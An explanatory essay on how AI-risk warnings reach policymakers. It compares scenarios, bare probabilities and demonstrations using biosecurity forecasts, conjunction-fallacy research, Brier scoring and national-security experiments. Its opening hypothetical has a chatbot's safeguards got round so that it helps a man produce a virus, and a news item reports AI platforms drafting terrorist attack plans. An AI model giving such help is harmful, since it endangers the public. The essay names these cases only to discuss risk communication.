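# Do concrete scenarios or bare probabilities move policymakers on AI risk?

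## What is being compared, and what would count as success

Governments hear warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) from researchers, company executives, forecasters and their own security agencies. Some warnings concern criminals who use AI to build weapons or break into computers, and others concern failures in infrastructure that relies on it. The gravest concern systems that escape human control and kill a large part of humanity. These worst outcomes have no precedent, so the people who warn of them cannot cite past cases as a flood planner can. Instead, they tell a story of how the harm might happen, estimate its probability, or show what an AI system can already do. Success could mean moving policymakers, meaning legislators, ministers and officials with a part in public decisions, or it could mean leaving them with a sound judgement. A message can do the first well and the second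 badly.

### One risk, three briefings

Imagine an official in a health ministry who must decide whether to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The worry is that AI will help somebody start an epidemic. Three advisers come to see the official.

One tells a story set in 2028. A man with some training in biology gets round a chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot helps him work out why his experiments keep failing. He buys genetic material from a supplier that doesn't check its customers, and he produces a working virus. He releases it, and more than 100,000 people die. This is a scenario, meaning a concrete account of a chain of events leading to an outcome, with actors, steps and often dates. It shows how the harm would happen, so the official can see where a rule might break the chain, such as at the supplier, which the ministry could regulate. It leaves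 out how likely these events are and how many other chains of events lead to the same outcome. The story is also vivid (concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture), and vividness has no fixed relation to likelihood.

Another adviser offers only a 1.5% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. This is a bare probability, meaning that it gives the chance of an outcome without explaining how it would happen. The figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The official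 can use such numbers to rank this danger against others. A yearly risk of 1.5% means roughly one such epidemic every 67 years, and 0.3% means one every 333.

But the figure leaves out a lot, including the experts' disagreement, which is large. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), a later survey of 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, reports a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The figure also doesn't help an official much in deciding what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether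 a given action would change that chance.

Their remedy is to ask conditional questions, and the biosecurity survey included some. Experts who assumed that AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza put the yearly risk at 1.25%. When they also assumed that AI companies had guarded their models against trickery and that the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders, they put it at 0.4%. These estimates bear on the ministry's choice, although they don't separate the effect of the law from that of the companies' safeguards. But they are no longer bare probabilities, because the conditions describe part of how the harm could happen or be prevented.

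The last adviser uses a demonstration, which shows an audience what a system or method can do now, either live or through test results. The adviser reports that in April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most of the forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. A demonstration can settle an argument about one link in the chain. Here it showed that the condition behind the 1.5% figure had been met, so the figure now applied.

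The other links remain untested. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025. Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of those with the models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Their forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both findings can be right, because a model may match virologists on a test and still not help a beginner enough to complete weeks of laboratory work. The models in that trial are also now more than a year old.

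Engineers would find it odd to choose among the three briefings. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They objected to multiplying probability by consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance, and they held that a single number is not enough to convey a risk. By their definition, the story gives one scenario and its consequence but no probability. The 1.5% is a total probability without the scenarios behind it, and the test result is a reason to revise some of the triplets.

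### What detail does to the odds

The official still has to decide how much weight a story deserves. The most important law of probability for that decision is the conjunction rule, set out by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Under this rule, two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. For example, every future in which a man makes a virus and releases it is also a future in which he makes a virus, and there are other futures in which he makes it and never releases it.

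Suppose each of the five steps in the 2028 story has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, which is far too generous. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the adviser adds a sixth detail that is 90% likely given the rest, such as the supplier being in a particular country, the chance falls to about 29%. The added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. People often judge it more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

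A sceptic can push this too far. The improbability of one story proves little about the outcome, because an outcome collects the chances of all the routes that lead to it. Tversky and Kahneman use the example of throwing a ten with two dice. A ten can come up as 4 and 6, as 5 and 5, or as 6 and 4; each has a chance of 1 in 36, and together they make 1 in 12. An epidemic has many more routes than a ten. With twenty separate routes, each at 1% and no two able to happen together, the chance of an epidemic would be 20%, yet an adviser who described any one of them in full would be describing something 99% likely not to happen. (If the routes could coincide and were independent of one another, the total would be about 18%.)

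So an official who finds a flaw in the story may have ruled out only that scenario, or many others as well, depending on which step is flawed. If the man's grievance seems far-fetched, other people have other grievances. But if no supplier anywhere will sell to an unchecked customer, every scenario that involves buying synthetic DNA is ruled out too. An improbable scenario is informative to the extent that similar scenarios share its important steps.

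The entries that Kaplan and Garrick call scenarios in their lists of risks are really categories. "Pipe break" at a nuclear plant, for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. They add a last category, "other", for everything the analysts failed to think of, and insist on giving it a probability too. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish a reference accident scenario, which represents a set of likely ones, from a worst-case scenario, which is the most damaging one physically possible, however unlikely. An official who mistakes a worst case for a reference case will be too alarmed, while one who mistakes a reference case for a worst case will dismiss it.

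Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on a probability, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate one. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a better story than a careful plan that fails in any of a hundred unlikely ways, even when the success and the failure are equally probable. A vivid scenario can therefore lead readers to overrate the route it describes and forget the routes it leaves out.

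### Attention, belief, accuracy, policy

A warning can work in at least four senses, and the easiest to observe is that it gets attention. Researchers usually measure attention as engagement, such as opening a message, clicking a link, attending a briefing or replying. Politicians also show it by calling hearings. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee began preparing hearings after government watchdogs found that the four most-used AI platforms all produced proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States when investigators asked. Holding hearings doesn't commit politicians to a view of how likely such an attack is, or to passing a law.

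The next sign of success is a change in belief. After learning the Active Site result, 65 of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues had surveyed answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Whether a belief is accurate is harder to judge, since nobody knows the true chance of such an outbreak. Some errors are still visible. An official who gives the 2028 story a 5% chance, and all human-caused epidemics together 2%, has broken the conjunction rule and must be wrong somewhere. Another test is whether a belief moved in the direction of the evidence and by a sensible amount. The forecasters did reasonably well on this test, because AI had helped the novices less than the forecasters expected, and on the whole they lowered their estimates slightly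 without abandoning them. A policymaker who went from terror to indifference on the same news would have overreacted, even though their belief changed more.

Lasting policy is a rule, budget or institution that persists after the message and the news around it have faded. Beliefs can also be durable in this sense. None of the four outcomes guarantees another. For example, a minister may remember a frightening briefing for years and do nothing about it, and a parliament may pass a sensible law on DNA orders in a panic over a story that virologists think absurd.

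### Scoring a forecast

Beliefs stated as numbers can be put to a stricter test, calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts for the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

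He also proposed a score. In its usual modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. Say two advisers forecast a major AI-assisted cyberattack within the year, one at 10% and one at 90%, and no attack comes. The 10% forecast scores 0.1², or 0.01. The 90% forecast scores 0.9², or 0.81. Had the attack come, the two scores would have changed places. (Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for the non-event as well, which doubles these figures.)

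Because the score squares the error, forecasters who exaggerate should expect a worse score. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and announces *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 10% and says so expects 0.09, while someone who believes 10% but announces 90% to get a minister's attention expects 0.73. An exaggerator may still get lucky on a single question, so the penalty is reliable only over many questions.

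For this reason, nobody can score a single probability of human extinction in time to help. If one expert puts extinction by 2100 at 1% and another at 10%, and humanity survives, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. The gap is trivial, and nobody would know it until 2101. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Even the epidemic figures would take a long time to tell apart, because ten years without a large human-caused epidemic are 97% likely if the yearly risk is 0.3% and still 86% likely if it is 1.5%.

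Forecasts of dated capabilities and incidents can be checked when the date arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, panellists predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, which suggests that the panel's forecast was too low. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The same survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth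 of humanity by 2100 at 10%, given rapid progress. An official can check the cybercrime forecast against the FBI's figures, but will not be in office in 2100 to check the catastrophe forecast.

How such questions are resolved depends a good deal on their wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count, because the company had already released the models.

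So far, accuracy on questions with set resolution dates has not shown whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Yet accuracy across the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim the better record. Sarma and colleagues likewise caution that calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vaguer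 ones. Dated forecasts can show an official whether AI is progressing faster or slower than expected, but they do not validate anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Warnings are also harder to score than rain forecasts because they can change the outcome they predict. If a ministry believes a 90% warning and prevents the harm, the adviser gets a poor score, 0.81, even though the warning was useful. Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem, because a forecast of "90% if the ministry does nothing" is not scored if the ministry acts.

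### What experiments and episodes can show

The evidence on how policymakers respond to warnings comes from randomised experiments and political episodes. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who receives which message. This makes the groups alike on average in party, seniority, prior worry and everything else, so a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. Active Site used the same method to test the effect of access to language models. The fall in forecasters' estimates after that trial, from 0.3% to 0.2%, is weaker evidence of cause. All of the forecasters learned the result, with no comparison group. They also saw one another's forecasts, and three months passed between the surveys, so part of the fall may be due to something other than the result.

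Randomised trials have limited use with politicians. Researchers can randomise emails, briefing papers and survey questions, but not elections or which senator gets a private demonstration of a new model. They also seldom follow their subjects for long. Trials can provide firm evidence about attention and often decent evidence about belief, but they rarely run long enough to show whether a law passes or stays in force.

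Unlike trials, episodes involve real ministers deciding on real bills, and they run for long enough to show whether any effect lasted. But it is much harder to establish cause in them. Officials choose whom to listen to, and those who are already worried are more likely to agree to hear an alarming message. Several messages also reach them at once, along with news, lobbying and the actions of rival governments. Historians tend to pick episodes in which something happened, since briefings that led to nothing leave little record.

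For example, the watchdogs' test came before the preparations for the Senate hearings, which fits the idea that the test caused those preparations. But an incoming chair has an agenda to fill anyway and may already have wanted hearings on AI. Committee plans drafted before the test would help show whether it made a difference, as would the behaviour of a similar committee whose chair never heard of the test.

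## The 1982 experiment in which forecasters overrated a detailed scenario

Under the conjunction rule, an outcome is always at least as probable as any scenario that ends in it. Professional forecasters should find this obvious. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their own work.

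### Two versions of a break with Moscow

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, also in 1983. No forecaster saw both versions. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

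Both groups thought their event very unlikely. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with the invasion, about 3.4 times as high, which violates the conjunction rule. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating when estimates differ by factors of ten.

The inconsistency is probably worse than that ratio suggests, because relations could also have broken down for reasons unrelated to Poland. If an invasion accompanied half of all such breaks, 0.47% for the two together would imply about 0.94% for a break of any kind, nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

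The experiment doesn't show which group's estimate was more accurate. The scenario may have made one group's estimate too high, or the other group's may have been too low because the bare question didn't make its members think of Poland. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is little evidence for one figure over the other when both are below 1%.

Other questions produced the same pattern with smaller gaps. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In a similar test, 245 students in British Columbia gave an average estimate of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

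Doctors did no better in their own field, even when they could compare the options directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank the symptoms a patient was likely to have. In one problem, the patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung. The options included partial paralysis, which is untypical of the condition, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the pair as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. When the researchers later told another group of doctors that they had made the same mistake, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

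### How a cause raises an estimate

Forecasters struggle to judge how likely a diplomatic break is when they can't think of a reason for one. Once the question mentions a Soviet invasion of Poland, they can consider the easier question of whether relations would break down after an invasion. Quite possibly they would, but the chance of a break given an invasion is a conditional probability, which the forecaster still has to multiply by the chance of an invasion. With invented figures, a 30% chance of a break after an invasion and a 1% chance of an invasion give a 0.3% chance of both. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people anchor on the higher conditional figure and don't adjust down far enough, so they mistake a plausible link between two events for a probable pair of events.

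To test how much the link between two details mattered, the researchers asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. The researchers then split the details between two unrelated men, so that the longer option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and Mr G. was over 55. The share making the error fell to 29%.

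A version with percentages suggests that people start from the answer to an easier question and adjust it too little, rather than simply giving that answer. Students who made the error estimated, on average, that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students were asked the easier question, what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and answered 59%.

Some causes make a scenario seem likelier than others do. In a problem about a businessman under police investigation, students thought it likelier that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. They suspected that the oil question produced a smaller gap because forecasters who read about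 a fall in consumption would think of a price rise anyway. If so, a scenario has the most influence when it describes a mechanism its audience would not have thought of, as scenarios about AI must often do for politicians.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios give planners an illusory sense of insight. A lawyer who fills a gap in the evidence with a guess about motive makes the case more coherent but less likely to be true. A political analyst does the same by adding plausible causes and typical consequences to a scenario. A planner who then uses the scenario to judge the odds will tend to rate it as more likely because of the added detail.

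### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky later worked with the psychologist Derek Koehler on a more general account. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

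*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, by listing what it covers, generally increases its support. For example, "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" gets more support than "death in an accident", although the two mean the same thing. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to the ones they remembered.

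Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tried this on 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. All of them read about a 67-year-old retired farmer who had just had a heart attack. Each then estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
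| He lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| He survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should total 100%. The formula explains why the estimates add up to more. Suppose each outcome has a support of 1 when someone names it, but the other three have a combined support of only 2 when lumped together as "anything else". Each named outcome then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%, and the four add up to about 133%.

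It also explains why the excess disappears when there are only two possibilities, since naming one then specifies the other. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the farmer's chance of surviving the hospital stay and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This counts against the simpler idea that people overrate whatever they are asked about. Because doctors know how such patients usually fare, the estimates could also be checked for accuracy, and all four groups in Tel Aviv had given estimates higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

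Tversky and Koehler found that the pattern was weaker when people judged frequencies rather than probabilities. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions in which the probabilities people assign to the parts add up to less than 100%.

Listing what an event covers doesn't change its true probability, and adding an invasion to a diplomatic break lowers it, but people tend to raise their estimates in both cases. This could affect a policymaker considerably, who may come out of a morning of briefings on five separate disasters with five estimates that can't all be right.

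### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect among specialists. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts work through scenarios for a country's future, including the possible break-up of Canada. As they imagined each future in more detail, they raised its probability, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

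The people most affected were those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and qualify their judgements. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, were less affected because they tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit it. This is a problem for anyone who uses scenarios to open minds, since the foxes forecast better in the rest of Tetlock's research. Their willingness to see how almost anything might happen led them to overestimate the probability of the scenarios they were given. The inflation shrank when Tetlock had the experts adjust their probabilities to add up to 100%. That takes little time, but it requires a full list of outcomes, including the unremarkable ones, which a briefing built around a single scenario doesn't provide.

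### The dispute over frequencies and the word "probable"

Critics have long argued that the conjunction fallacy arises partly from how psychologists word their questions. Most of the argument concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

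The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disagreed that this was an error. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that researchers had ignored the distinction between the probability of a single case and a relative frequency. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so for them a statement about Linda alone has no probability to get wrong. Most of the errors go away when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

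Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, added an explanation based on language. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Twenty other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, and none broke the rule.

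The wording explains only part of that difference. Across the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the typical error rate was 87% when people ranked the options by probability and 17% when they estimated frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed a little under half of that gap to the difference between ranking and estimating.

Tversky and Kahneman had already reported the effect of frequencies in their 1983 paper. In the heart-attack survey, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. They thought that counting people made it easier to see that one group lay inside the other. They also ran a test that never used the word "probable". Students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they picked came up in rolls of a die, and one sequence was the same as another but with an extra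 green at the front. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% bet on this longer sequence, which could win only if the shorter one did too.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky predicted that frequency wording would help people who saw both descriptions but do little for people who saw only one. They asked Stanford students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, how many were bank tellers and active feminists, or both. Among students who estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the rule that the second number can't exceed the first. But when separate groups each estimated one, the median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers.

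Gigerenzer answered that nobody in such a comparison has contradicted themselves, since each person judged only one description. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was no better than saying a trial can't show that one drug is more effective than another because no patient took both. Collins, who compares the two sides in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, agrees with Kahneman and Tversky on this point, but also agrees with Gigerenzer that they should have said more about the mental processes involved. The comparison between groups is more relevant to judging the effect of a briefing, because a minister usually hears either the story or the bare outcome and has no reason to work out what they would have thought of the other.

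Hertwig also objected that the Stanford phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everybody who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only the colleagues who are friends. In his own test in Munich, separate groups each estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit one description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". The effect disappeared with the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average was 125.

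Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed on a joint test, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, compared the ambiguous "and" with "and are", which both men accepted as clear. In each of three experiments, separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. In some conditions, they also estimated other categories, such as schoolteachers.

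| Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The clear wording produced the error about as strongly as the ambiguous one when other categories were present. It removed the error when there was nothing else to judge, which surprised Kahneman. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of the causes, and Kahneman accepted that people overcome the bias in some conditions. They agreed that comparing categories makes the error more likely, but not on why. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had mainly lowered the estimate for plain bank tellers, so a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing which categories to include. A second character, a rebellious artist called James,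 produced no error in the first experiment. The argument about the meaning of "and" went on for at least another decade, and Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, disputed a later version of Hertwig's case.

Frequency wording greatly reduces the error when one person judges both descriptions. When separate groups each judge one description, the error can persist despite frequency wording and clear grammar, depending on what else people are judging at the time.

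The Istanbul result holds up fairly well against these objections. The forecasters chose percentages from a scale, so most of them were probably not rating how good the story was. A few may have read "an invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension" as meaning either event, which would make the higher figure reasonable. But the students' flood question described an earthquake "causing" a flood, which can't be read that way, and the more detailed scenario still received higher estimates. The size of the effect is less certain, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and said the problems were no guide to how common such errors are. Frequency wording would also be hard to apply to the forecasters' question, which concerned a single year, 1983. The same is true of a catastrophe that has never happened.

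### When a scenario should raise an estimate

If the bare question made the Istanbul forecasters' estimates too low, the scenario improved some of them. Redelmeier and colleagues found signs of such neglect in a second test, in which 59 hospital doctors at Stanford considered a young woman who had come to the emergency department with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

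The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69% in total, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. Some doctors in the first group had apparently overlooked diseases they knew, or given them too little thought. These results don't show which group's figures were more accurate, but forgetting appendicitis in such a patient is a serious mistake, and the longer list guards against it.

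A list of possible diagnoses can change decisions too. In another test, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% when it gave the same symptoms but also mentioned four more serious conditions.

A scenario should therefore raise an estimate when it contains something the estimate had left out. For example, an official might put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, then hear a story in which the culprit buys DNA from a foreign supplier that doesn't check its customers. If the official had already allowed for such suppliers, the estimate should stay at 0.3%. If the official had assumed there were none, and now gives that route a 0.1% chance, the total should rise to 0.4%, provided the new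 route doesn't overlap with the old ones. The culprit's name, grievance and home town shouldn't change the estimate, even if they make the story much easier to picture.

Evidence about a single step should also raise the estimate, but only through the routes that include that step. Suppose one route accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, and a demonstration raises the official's estimate for one step in that route from 20% to 60%. The route's contribution triples to 0.3 points, and the total rises to 0.5%. Tripling the whole estimate, to 0.9%, would be right only if every route to the epidemic included that step.

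Writing down an estimate for the outcome before hearing the story makes it easier to see what the story changed and to ask why. Redelmeier and colleagues also recommend unpacking the alternatives in as much detail as the possibility under discussion. For the official, that means hearing how the plot might fail, for instance because the supplier refuses the order, the experiments don't work or the police find the laboratory first.

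## Numerical probabilities given to national security officials

An adviser can mislead an official about the odds with just a vague phrase, without telling a story. The best-known example comes from the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed landing of Cuban exiles that Fidel Castro's forces defeated within three days in April 1961.

### "A fair chance"

Before President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to evaluate the CIA's plan. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the chiefs privately agreed that it had about a 30% chance of success. Their written report described this as "a fair chance", without a percentage. Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as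 favourable and later resented that his advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly.

The 30% figure rests on Gray's recollection, published in a 1979 book by Peter Wyden. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's memorandum to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, confirms the wording but also shows that Kennedy had other reasons for optimism. The Chiefs judged that the air strikes, parachute drop and sea landing should each succeed under certain conditions, and they rated the odds of initial military success favourably. Ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The whole plan could be no more likely to succeed than that last step, but someone who had just read that several steps should succeed might well take "fair" to mean better than even.

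It's also hard to say that a written "30%" would have stopped the invasion. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* shows that the chiefs were assessing a landing at Trinidad, on a different part of the Cuban coast, before the planners changed the site.

Intelligence agencies have since tried to standardize the meaning of such phrases. But *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American and British scales and found that they differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American scale and 15–20% on the British one.

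Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as more than 90%. Ho and colleagues analysed how British and Australian readers understood sentences from an IPCC report when they had the panel's definitions available. Only about a quarter of the readers' estimates fell within the official ranges. Scales based on what American readers thought the phrases meant did better, but matched at most half of the estimates.

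Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to the seven categories on the intelligence agencies' scales. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions did contain information. This is evidence against the usual argument for using words, which is that numbers would suggest more precision than analysts have.

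### A hostage rescue in words and in percentages

Even an accurate number could do harm if it made officials too sure of themselves. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 students in advanced military education, 208 at the US National War College and 199 at Air University. Most were American officers at around the rank of colonel, and about a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The researchers also tested 1,458 members of the American public, recruited online.

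The War College students and the public read about three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. In the rescue proposal, the terrorist group ISIS is holding three American aid workers. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The rest read that these chances were 65% and 80%. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information. Each proposal also had more hopeful and less hopeful versions. The Air University students read only the middle version of the rescue.

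| Participants | Proposals | Change in support when odds were in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| War College | Rescue, middle version | −0.92 |
| Air University | Rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
| Public | Rescue, middle version | −0.98 |
| War College | All | −0.10 (within chance) |
| Public | All | −0.45 |

Numerical probabilities reduced support for the middle version of the rescue by nearly a point in all three samples. Average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11 among the Air University students and rose less in the other samples. These results are good evidence against the fear that numbers push officials into rash action. They are weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious in general, because the War College students barely changed their views on the drone strike or the aid to local forces.

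Friedman and colleagues leave open why support fell. One possibility is that numbers made the overall odds easier to work out. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are at the compound, and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the raid has a 52% chance of saving them. Few readers would attempt the same calculation with words. On the scale the researchers used, "likely" covered roughly 57–71% and "very likely" 71–86%, so the result could be anywhere from 41% to 61%.

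Another possibility is that officials dislike basing a decision on numbers. Confusion seems a poor explanation, since participants who saw numbers were slightly more confident in their decisions, though the difference could be due to chance. Greater caution also isn't necessarily better judgement. When hostages' lives are at stake, a 52% chance may be worth taking, and waiting for better information may do more harm than good.

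### When officials supply the numbers

Numbers helped less when officials had to produce them. In a second experiment, the War College students estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, for example, that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half gave percentages, and half chose from seven phrases, which the researchers converted into numbers for scoring.

Participants who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Most of the gap in scores came from the least accurate participants. Among those who scored better than the median, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Its size also depends on how one converts the phrases into numbers, and two other methods gave gaps of 6% and 8%.

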